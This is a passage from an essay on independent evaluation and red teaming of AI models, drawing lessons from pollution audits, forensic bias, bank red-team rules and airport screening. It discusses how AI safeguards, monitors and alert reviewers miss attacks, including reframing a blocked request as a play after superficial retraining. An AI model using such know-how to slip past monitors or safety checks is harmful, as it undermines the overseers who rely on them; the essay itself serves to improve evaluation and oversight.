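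Real disagreement has produced larger effects. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, with information about the candidates divided among the members. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did significantly better, even when nobody's first choice was right, and better still when one member favoured the right candidate from the start. Disagreement helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the case more intensively.

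Stasser and Titus had expected something similar but didn't find it. When they divided the information so that members would split between candidates B and C, only 12% of groups chose A, compared with 24% when the information favoured B for everyone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two conditions had only 17 and 21 groups. The researchers also assigned people at random, so some groups in the "conflict" version may have had little conflict. The 2006 study provides better evidence because it examined the disagreements that members actually had.

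A group's habits and procedures can help as well. In an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, groups with a norm of critical thinking did better than groups with a norm of consensus. Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong and explain why, which improved their exchange of information and their decisions. Both teams in a joint test could try the same exercise by imagining that someone has misused the model a month after release and working out which flaw they missed.

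The evidence on holding people accountable is less consistent. Esser describes a 1991 experiment in which groups made better and less risky decisions when they had to answer for them. But Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which accountability to an outside audience did not help groups whose members held different information. Publishing an evaluator's report may therefore encourage care without revealing a fact that only one tester knows.

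An outside evaluator is well placed to be a real dissenter because she comes from another organisation and may have studied the model differently. To do this, she needs to form her own view before the developer explains what it thinks. Even if she wrongly tells a meeting that the monitor fails on uploaded files, the argument may still lead someone to check the logs and find a flaw that neither team had suspected.

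## What auditors and inspectors show about pay and familiarity

Unlike the students in those experiments, auditors and inspectors often have a client to please, and many return to the same client year after year. Researchers have measured how pay and familiarity affect what auditors and inspectors report, and the best studies compare those reports with independent evidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

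Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

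Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
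- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, without warning the factory or the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges recheck a sample of those factories too.

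Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles. They placed 73% just inside it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The rechecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new arrangement cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at factories assigned to it than at those under the old system, so the result can't be due to more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

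About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was only slightly over. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

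The experiment cannot show which of the four parts produced these results, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would fail without the others. If the regulator had only raised the fee, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. If it had only added rechecks, factories could still have looked for a lenient auditor.

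Some evidence suggests that the bonuses worked. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, with no such jump elsewhere. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed that season may have caused the jump. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

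### Bias without corrupt intent

Many of the Gujarat auditors presumably knew that their numbers were wrong. An evaluator can also favour a client while trying to be fair.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how likely sex offenders were to reoffend. The experts first attended a two-day workshop on the scoring methods. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they returned weeks later, met an attorney and all scored the same four case files, which they believed were a selection from a large set. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

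Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the prosecution's experts averaged about three points more in the three main cases on a psychopathy checklist scored out of 40. When the researchers compared every pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher nearly a third of the time. The gap was smaller on the other scale, the Static-99.

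Psychologists call this adversarial allegiance. In real trials, lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them, so Murrie and Boccaccini assigned experts to sides at random to rule this out, as they explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014). Not every expert showed the bias. Many experts knew that allegiance was a problem in their field but didn't think it affected them, and seeing their own scores afterwards didn't change their minds. An evaluator's sincere statement that a contract hasn't influenced her is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

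Allegiance can also affect which true figures an expert reports. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators, in which those who usually worked for the defence preferred to present Static-99 results in ways that conveyed the lowest possible risk. AI evaluators face similar choices. METR published the full range of its estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic, but an evaluator who reported only one end of such a range could mislead readers without stating anything false.

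A commissioned AI test has less protection against allegiance than a trial does. A court can hear experts from both sides, while the public often hears only from the evaluator the developer chose. But a developer may want to find its own flaws, whereas a prosecutor wants a conviction. If the developer's staff make clear that they want to hear about problems, allegiance might even make an evaluator look harder.

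### Inspectors who come back

An auditor who returns to a site knows it better but may also trust it more. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 factories that supply international companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, which fits the Gujarat results.

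All-male teams and teams with less experience or training reported fewer violations. Auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with more education did not, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014). This is a warning against judging AI testing teams by their members' research records. The researchers did not assign the teams at random, though, so different kinds of teams may have visited different kinds of factories.

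A returning team may also report fewer violations either because it has become lenient or because the factory fixed what the team found last time. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, avoids this problem by comparing seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls.

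The results of an investigator's first visit to a plant predicted the risk of a recall well, but the results of later visits by the same investigator predicted it much less well. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that recalls also became more likely, by 21% after the second visit and 57% after the third. Ball suspects that investigators become complacent. Siemsen suggests that the plant's managers become complacent, relaxing their standards because they know the investigator, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*.

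Another possible explanation for the extra recalls is that the FDA sent the same investigator back to plants that already had problems. But that wouldn't easily explain why the inspection results became less informative, because an investigator who knew a troubled plant well should have been better at judging it.

INFORMS, the journal's publisher, claims in its press release *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that rotating investigators could reduce recalls by 20%, which looks optimistic. The paper's appendix lists 4,767 inspections, of which 1,285 were second visits by the same investigator and 285 were third or later visits. If every inspection counts equally and visits after the third are as risky as the third, replacing all repeat visits with first visits would reduce recalls by only about 8%. The true figure could be higher if investigators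 returned most often to the plants with the most recalls.

### Making companies change auditors

Financial regulators have argued for decades about whether to force companies to change their auditors. Before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of such a rule, but the act did not include one. The United Kingdom requires listed companies to change their auditors.

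The evidence is mixed. In 2004, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy compared American companies caught in accounting fraud with similar companies that had not been. Fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a company, and they found no sign that it became more likely after a long relationship. A new auditor may not know the business well enough to notice signs of fraud. But these companies had mostly changed auditors by choice, and a company planning fraud might have wanted a new auditor for that reason.

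Italy offers a closer test because it limited auditors to three three-year terms. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that auditors were stricter in the third term, when the client could no longer reappoint them. In China, where the partner in charge of an audit must change periodically, Clive Lennox and colleagues found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first.

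These results are compatible because new auditors lack knowledge of the client, while auditors who hope for another term have a reason to be lenient. An auditor's best year may therefore be the last one before a compulsory change. A new partner can rely on colleagues who already know the client, so less knowledge is lost. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need a lot of time to learn a client's books.

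Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little by itself when clients choose their auditors. The auditors who invented readings there were already limited to three years at each factory. When they had to leave one factory, they still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired by the next.

An evaluator inside an AI company probably has more to learn than a device inspector, and AI systems change faster than devices. Replacing METR's whole team at Anthropic every year would waste much of what its members had learned. Replacing only two of the six each year would let the others teach the newcomers, although the newcomers might also pick up their colleagues' assumptions.

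### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat results apply most directly to evaluators that a developer chooses and pays. They apply less directly to METR, which takes no fee but still relies on developers for access and free use of their models. A central fund could buy computing credits for evaluators but could not give them access to an unreleased model, so a developer could still withhold that access from an evaluator it disliked.

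The lack of an agreed standard is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second engineer could repeat a reading at the same place with the same method. Another team can also repeat some AI tests, such as one showing that an attack works half the time on a particular version of a model. But if two teams search freely for flaws and find different ones, neither has necessarily made a mistake. There would then be no standard for judging accuracy and awarding a bonus for it, and a bonus for each flaw would encourage evaluators to report trivial ones.

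Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the factories in the study. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of AI evaluators who often share professional circles and views about risk with developers' staff. Random assignment would stop a developer from picking its favourite evaluator, but the one assigned might still think much like the developer's staff.

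Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat at least partly because the regulator punished the worst factories. Few AI developers face anything similar, so better reports may change less in AI until someone has to act on them. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it names no authority to approve the auditors.

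### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Two proposals would have a fund choose and pay AI evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, which was then roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money, and evaluators would rotate after a set period.

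Their plan relies on developers joining voluntarily, and a developer that dislikes the fund's choices could stop contributing. They also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. That might get the fund started quickly, but it would give the companies a say in its rules.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. They compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to another agency. Under their plan:

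- Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan, and a fund administrator would choose among them.
- A developer could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.
- The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings.
- A separate body would review some evaluations at random, and a reserve would pay for repeating tests.
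- An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and evaluators could report that a developer had not provided enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

The last of these deals with the problem that a fund can't supply access. The random reviews resemble the rechecks in Gujarat, though reviewing an evaluator's work is easier to fake than repeating a measurement. The paper's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work for Humane Intelligence, so they may benefit from a fund that pays for evaluations.

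A serious objection to this plan is that it may be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues themselves note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. Bidding, security checks and arbitration could easily take longer. The fund could avoid some of the delay by approving evaluators in advance and assigning them to a developer for a year or more, instead of to a single model.

Developers may also object to letting in people they didn't choose, because a leaked training method would do far more damage than a leaked pollution reading. The proposal includes background checks, controlled workspaces and penalties for evaluators who mishandle secrets. These would reduce the risk, but they would also favour large evaluators that can afford the security.

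A central fund could also make evaluators more alike. Both proposals include a list of approved testing methods, which would help keep out careless work. But evaluators who all choose from the same list are more likely to miss the same flaws. The fund could set aside part of its budget for methods not on the list and require only that evaluators explain them and record the results.

A developer could try part of the Gujarat arrangement without waiting for a law by keeping its chosen evaluator and letting an outside body assign a second team to repeat a random share of the tests. This would be weaker than the full arrangement, since Duflo and colleagues expect rechecks to work poorly when clients can still choose a lenient auditor. But it would show readers how often a second team gets the same result, which they can rarely see now.

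## Red teams and blue teams in security, and their use for AI

In Gujarat, neither the factories nor their auditors knew which pollution readings a second team would repeat. Organisers of security exercises also rely on surprise. They keep the test secret from the blue team while the red team attacks, and bring the two teams together only afterwards. In the published joint tests of AI models, the developer and the evaluator have mostly cooperated from the start.

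### How a bank test works

Regulators in the European Union have written detailed rules for testing banks this way. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out rules that national authorities can choose to adopt. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, 2022) makes such tests compulsory for major financial firms, and the European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives the steps and deadlines.

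A test starts when an authority notifies a bank that it must hold one. The bank then has six months to define the scope, meaning the critical functions, such as payments, that the testers will try to reach. Its board and the authority both approve the scope. The rules of engagement forbid testers to attack systems outside the scope, destroy equipment without authorisation or deliberately interrupt critical functions.

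A small control team, mostly the bank's own staff, manages the test. It uses a code name for the test and tells nobody in the blue team, which includes the staff who watch for intrusions and respond to them. The Commission explains that people who know about a test are likely to be more alert than on a normal working day.

The red team, by contrast, gets plenty of information. An outside company spends about four weeks studying the bank and the criminals or states most likely to attack it, then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. This gives the bank some influence over where the testers look, as an AI developer has when it briefs an evaluator. But outsiders propose the scenarios, and the authority must approve the resulting report before the attack begins.

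The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and targets the bank's live systems. Testers report every week to the control team and to the authority's test managers. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's login. Without this help, they could spend all 12 weeks on one strong barrier and never test for weaknesses behind it.

When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team what has happened. The red team has four weeks to write its report. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the blue team writes its own report, and the two teams replay the attack step by step. They also hold a purple teaming exercise, where they might try an attack that the red team didn't have time for. Finally, the bank gives the authority a plan that lists, for each weakness, the cause, the repair, the staff responsible and the risk of not fixing it.

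The blue team receives the red team's report before it has to submit its own, which could affect what its members remember noticing. A bank could avoid this by having them write down what they saw before they read the red team's report.

### Why the joint work comes last

Purple teaming has been a compulsory part of TIBER-EU since the ECB updated the framework in 2025, but the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) states that purple teaming is not meant to replace the secret phase. The secret phase should come first because a blue team that already knows about the test can't show how it would have responded without warning. The teams can still cooperate after the surprise attack.

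If the blue team notices something, the control team can, for example, keep the exercise secret by explaining the activity as a routine local test or by pausing until suspicion fades. The ECB warns that testers often waste such a pause by resuming with the same attack the blue team already detected.

Joint work during the attack phase is a last resort and needs the authority's approval. It may be justified if the blue team has discovered the test and secrecy can't be restored, if its response is about to disrupt payments, or if real criminals attack at the same time. In one method, called "catch-and-release", the blue team reports each suspicious sign and the red team confirms whether it was responsible. If so, the blue team unblocks the account or machine so the attack can continue.

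The ECB and the Commission base these rules on experience from earlier tests and cite no controlled comparison with other arrangements. The case for secrecy is strong when a test checks whether people will notice an attack, but weaker when it checks whether specific software has a flaw, because the flaw is there whether or not anyone knows about the test.

### Who may test a bank

A bank normally chooses its own testers, but the authority can reject them. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each. Together, they must have worked on at least five similar tests. These requirements keep out beginners, but they may narrow the choice to people who trained at the same few firms. The Commission allows exceptions if the bank deals with the added risk.

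Some firms may use their own staff as testers, with the authority's approval. An internal team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group for the previous 12 months. The firm also needs a policy for assessing their conflicts of interest. Under DORA, firms that use internal testers must hire external ones for every third test, and the most significant banks may use only external testers. A team that mixes the two counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement to use external testers by adding one outsider to its own team.

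Significant banks must run a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). A smaller firm testing at that pace could go nine years between tests by external teams. Its systems and staff might change almost completely in that time.

Banks choose and pay their testers, much as the Gujarat factories did. But a TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail result, so a bank gains less by hiring a lenient team. It still gains something, because each finding creates work and the bank's supervisor sees the plan for fixing the problems. The Commission encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank while a test is running, which may make the bank's staff more open with the test managers.

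### Airport security before 2001

A red team can do its job well and still change very little. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team of four to eight people after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The team secretly tested security at airports in the United States and abroad. The FAA's local offices also ran tests, but they had to put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its fake bomb among other items, as a terrorist might.

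The red team reported high failure rates throughout its existence. At Frankfurt in 1996, airline screeners missed the device in the first 13 suitcases. The FAA suspended the tests for a few months to give the airlines time to improve. When the tests resumed, the screeners missed the device in the next 18 suitcases. Officials had planned 60 tests but stopped after 31.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a member of the team, Bogdan Dzakovic, alleged that FAA managers had suppressed its findings to protect the airlines. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) investigated and found no evidence of this. It did find that FAA headquarters sent airlines letters asking for corrections but didn't track whether the airlines made them. The local offices responsible for checking usually didn't receive copies of the letters, and the red team heard little about what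 happened to its findings. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, told the President that the FAA had "grossly mismanaged" the programme and endangered the public.

The FAA also considered the red team's findings unsuitable grounds for fining airlines, because the tests went beyond the standard criteria that the airlines' contractors knew. The tests' realism made them useful, but it also made it harder to penalize airlines for failing them. The same could happen to an AI evaluator who finds a serious problem that the developer's written policy doesn't cover.

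Dzakovic also objected to a 1999 instruction to contact local FAA security managers before testing a type of explosives detector. The team's manager said he wanted to avoid wasted trips to airports where the machine was out of service. Failure rates were slightly higher after the instruction, which seems to count against the idea that warnings help defenders perform better. But the managers weren't supposed to learn the exact dates, and the later results may include both tests with notice and tests without it, because Dzakovic says he went back to unannounced tests after two trips.

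### A war game and an intelligence panel

In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game with 13,500 participants that cost $250 million to prepare and run. These figures come from an Army Times article reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. OODA Loop recounts that he launched a surprise attack on a fleet of 16 American ships early in the game.

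The organisers suspended the game, "refloated" the ships and changed the rules. They made Van Riper's side switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that the American side could destroy them. Van Riper complained that the game was "almost entirely scripted" and that the organisers had rigged it to validate the ideas it was supposed to test. General Peter Pace defended the restart, arguing that ending the game on the first day would have wasted the other 13 days.

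Pace's argument was reasonable, because thousands of people were in place and could still learn something. Developers also restart tests for good reasons, as OpenAI did when it repaired its safeguards and had UK AISI attack them again. Restarting becomes a problem if the organisers present the second result as if it were the first, or don't disclose the restrictions they placed on the red team. Gary Anderson, who was on the red team, and Dave Dilegge write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the command that ran the game never regained its credibility.

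The red team's account is also incomplete. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), the opposing force's senior mentor calls his evaluations subjective and says his side could watch the Americans test their new operational concepts but couldn't see the effect of the exercise's other initiatives.

Unlike the FAA's red team, Team B was mostly wrong, yet people listened to it. In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George Bush, asked this panel of outside experts to compete with government analysts in assessing Soviet strategic forces and aims. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was trying to gain the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), this conclusion influenced later official estimates, even though such a strike would have been so uncertain that the Soviets probably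 couldn't have gained much from the capability. The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Team B*, examined the declassified records and found that "virtually all" of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong.

The panel's members were independent of the government's analysts but held similar views to one another. Paul Warnke, an arms control official at the time, wrote that they had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm", as Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* reports. Warnke disagreed with them about the Soviet threat, but Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* also describes the members as hardline. A panel chosen this way will probably catch real threats, but it is also very likely to report false ones.

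The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical faults the panel identified, such as looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, persist in American intelligence work. Both judgements could be right, since people can spot a real weakness in someone else's method and still reach a worse answer. For AI evaluation, this is a reason to choose outside evaluators with different expectations about the risks, and to include some systems known to be harmless when testing the evaluators' judgement.

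### From a bank to an AI model

Most parts of a bank test have an equivalent in AI, but published joint tests don't use all of them.

| Part of the test | Bank | AI model and its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Systems behind critical functions | Model, filters, monitors and user accounts |
| Blue team | Staff who detect and stop intrusions | Staff who build safeguards, read alerts and ban users |
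| Control team | A few people who know about the test | A few people who know which accounts belong to testers |
| Secret | That a test is happening | The testers' accounts and timing; from the model, that it is in a test |
| Detection | Someone notices the intrusion | A filter blocks a request, or a monitor flags it and a person acts |
| Leg-up | A login or access to an internal network | A model with some guardrails removed |
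| Fix | Repair software, change settings, train staff | Change filters or permissions, or retrain the model |

OpenAI's description of its work with UK AISI mentions weekly meetings but no secret testing phase. Secrecy matters little for an automatic filter, which treats a request the same way whether or not its designers know that testers sent it, but it matters more for the staff who respond to flagged accounts. Suppose a monitor flags an account that has spent a week asking about dangerous viruses. If the staff know that UK AISI is testing that month, they may assume the account is a tester's and do nothing, or they may investigate it faster than usual. In either case, OpenAI would learn little from the test about how its staff would treat a real attacker.

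A developer could measure this by letting an outside evaluator use ordinary customer accounts without telling the staff who review alerts. A small control team would know about the accounts and could stop the test if someone was about to call the police. The evaluator would record how long a person took to act. Afterwards, both sides could go through the missed alerts together.

The head of a control team is also responsible for the whole exercise from day to day, and nobody clearly had that responsibility in the Irregular tests. If one named person had been in charge of checking the isolation, Anthropic and Irregular would have been less likely to leave it unchecked, although that person could still have made a mistake.

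The comparison works less well for repairs. If testers get into a bank through a faulty setting, an engineer can usually find the setting and correct it. A developer usually can't find the part of a model that causes a harmful answer, so it may instead train the model on the examples in the evaluator's report. Suppose the report contains ten prompts that get dangerous instructions by asking for them as a computer program. After retraining, the model refuses all ten, but it still gives the instructions when someone asks for them as a play, because the training didn't remove the underlying cause.

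Banks can make superficial repairs too, which is presumably why the Commission requires them to analyse the cause of each finding. AI developers sometimes fix more than the reported example, as Anthropic did when it restructured its safeguards to deal with a whole class of attack. An evaluator can check for a superficial repair by writing new versions of the attack after the developer has finished, since a model that has only learned the old prompts would pass if they were rerun.

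Scope is also harder to define for AI, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might help someone do in the way a bank can list its payment systems. Feffer and colleagues found that developers often respond by giving testers broad instructions, hoping they will find a wide range of problems. Some testers with little time instead returned repeatedly to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. AI testers also have few past cases showing how someone would use AI to cause a catastrophe, whereas a bank's testers can learn from a record of past attacks.

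People often disagree about what counts as harm from an AI model. People testing a bank's security have "flags", such as reaching a certain database, and both teams can see whether the testers succeeded. If a model explains how a virus spreads between people, one expert may see a useful biology lesson and another a step towards a weapon. Replaying the conversation won't resolve that disagreement. The teams can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on examples of harmful and harmless answers, but they will then share any mistakes in those examples.

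### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that treating red teaming as an answer to every AI risk came close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises on early systems, including GPT‑4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The exercises had different goals and methods, and the organisers of only half of them published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. One organiser released 38,961 attacks, while others withheld details as too sensitive.

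They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but objected that outsiders could not tell whether this was happening. They proposed questions for organisers to answer, such as which version of the model they are testing, what level of risk is acceptable, who will see the report and who is responsible for repairs.

Later joint tests have addressed part of the complaint. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent led OpenAI to fix security flaws, so that test is hard to dismiss as theatre. But the companies still chose what to tell the public about these tests, so outsiders still have difficulty judging them.

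The EU's bank tests suggest that red teaming can be clearly defined. The Commission settles many of the questions on Feffer and colleagues' list in law, including who may test, who receives the reports and what a repair plan must contain. The findings are not made public, and testers may not disclose them without authorisation, but an authority follows the test and sees the repair plan. Most AI developers have no equivalent authority overseeing their joint tests, so scrutiny of those tests depends more on publication.

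Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the people, software and organisation around it. They propose red teaming a system at seven stages: first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, for example, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. A dedicated blue team would work alongside the red team throughout. They warn that red teaming becomes "performative" if nobody tracks the findings, makes the repairs and checks that they work, which is close to what went wrong at the FAA.

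The incidents of 2026 support the wider view, since a team that only sent prompts to a model would not have found the fault in Irregular's test environment. Such a team would also miss faults in the permissions a company gives its own AI agents.

However, a wider scope could worsen the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues criticised. A team that has to question everything from a product's purpose to its retirement may examine nothing thoroughly, and its work would be hard to judge. Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework and recommendations, but no trial showing that teams that follow them find more flaws.

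A red team that is involved early also loses its technical independence under IEEE 1012, because its members helped shape the safeguards they later attack. A developer could have its own staff question the plans from the start, then bring in outsiders who had no part in those discussions to attack the finished system.

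## Measures against complacency in a joint test

Outsiders who had no part in designing a safeguard can still stop looking hard for flaws in it. They may also search carefully but in the same places as the developer, or find a flaw and then play it down. Developers and evaluators have tried few of the remedies in tests of AI models, so most of the evidence on them comes from airports, forensic laboratories and psychology experiments.

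### Why attention falls

People are more likely to miss something if it rarely appears. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images missed 11% of common targets, 25% of rarer ones and 52% of very rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners missed rare targets too.

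Targets are rarer in real screening than in most experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts them at well below 1% of cases in both cancer and airport baggage screening. Serious failures of a well-defended AI model are probably rarer still, so a reviewer may miss a larger share of the flaws in a good system than in a bad one.

These experiments are most relevant to people who read transcripts or check alerts. People who invent attacks have less repetitive work, and rarity may affect them less.

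People also check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and can't be cured by simple practice. The review also describes automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Both individuals and teams show this bias, and instructions don't prevent it.

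Suppose an AI model grades 10,000 conversations in a joint test and wrongly passes 20 harmful ones. A reviewer who rereads 500 of its "safe" verdicts, chosen at random, will come across about one of the 20. By then she may have agreed with the grader several hundred times and be reading quickly. Telling her to concentrate probably won't help much, so it makes more sense to change what she sees or how she works.

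### Searching separately and sealing the results

Teams that search separately can't steer each other towards the same flaws. They agree beforehand on what counts as a flaw and who will use which methods. Each tester then searches and logs findings alone, and they compare results only when the search is over. The experiments with software inspectors support this order, as do the experiments in which groups did better when they exchanged facts before preferences.

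Adding a second person is not enough by itself. After the 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together was among the six that failed. Later experiments with two searchers had mixed results.

Working separately is slower, because an evaluator may spend a day on a question that an engineer could answer in a minute. The developer could name one contact who explains how the system works but doesn't say where it is weak. If that person keeps a record of the questions and answers, others can later check whether an answer gave too much away.

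Sealing the first findings means giving a dated copy to someone outside both teams before anyone compares notes. The Houston Forensic Science Center does something similar when it examines bullets and cartridge cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the laboratory's "blind verification", in which the second examiner can't see the first one's notes and conclusions, which are ordinarily available. The two examiners discuss the evidence only after a manager has reviewed both sets of conclusions.

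A seal also makes it harder to soften a finding unnoticed. If an evaluator calls a flaw "critical" in the sealed copy and "moderate" in the final report, whoever holds the sealed copy can ask why. The evaluator can protect secrets by publishing only a hash, a short code calculated from the document. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the document can use it to check that nobody has altered the text.

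First findings are often wrong, and publishing all of them would embarrass developers over mistakes that a short conversation could correct. It would be enough to keep the first findings confidential and require a brief reason for each change. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar rule for test plans, under which evaluators would record the plan before testing, justify later changes, and report the results of planned tests separately from exploratory findings.

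### Revealing context in stages

An evaluator who works separately at first will eventually need the developer's knowledge, which may then bias the evaluator's judgment. Forensic scientists have faced a similar problem, because background information about a case can change what an examiner sees. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had begun to see features in the blurred print after looking at Mayfield's clear one.

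Some forensic laboratories now give examiners information in a fixed order, a method called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's. She can change her description afterwards, but the record shows what she changed and when.

In 2011 Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave DNA evidence from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing else about the case. The original analysts, who knew the background, had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four called the evidence inconclusive. The study covered a single case, so it can't show how often background information affects analysts' conclusions.

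In a joint test, the developer could start by giving evaluators the model, the raw logs and an explanation of how the safeguards work. It would share the list of known vulnerabilities after the evaluators had sealed their first findings. Last, it would share its views on how serious each flaw is, once the evaluators had recorded their own. This order would reduce the kind of steering that seemed to occur in the AuditBench experiment.

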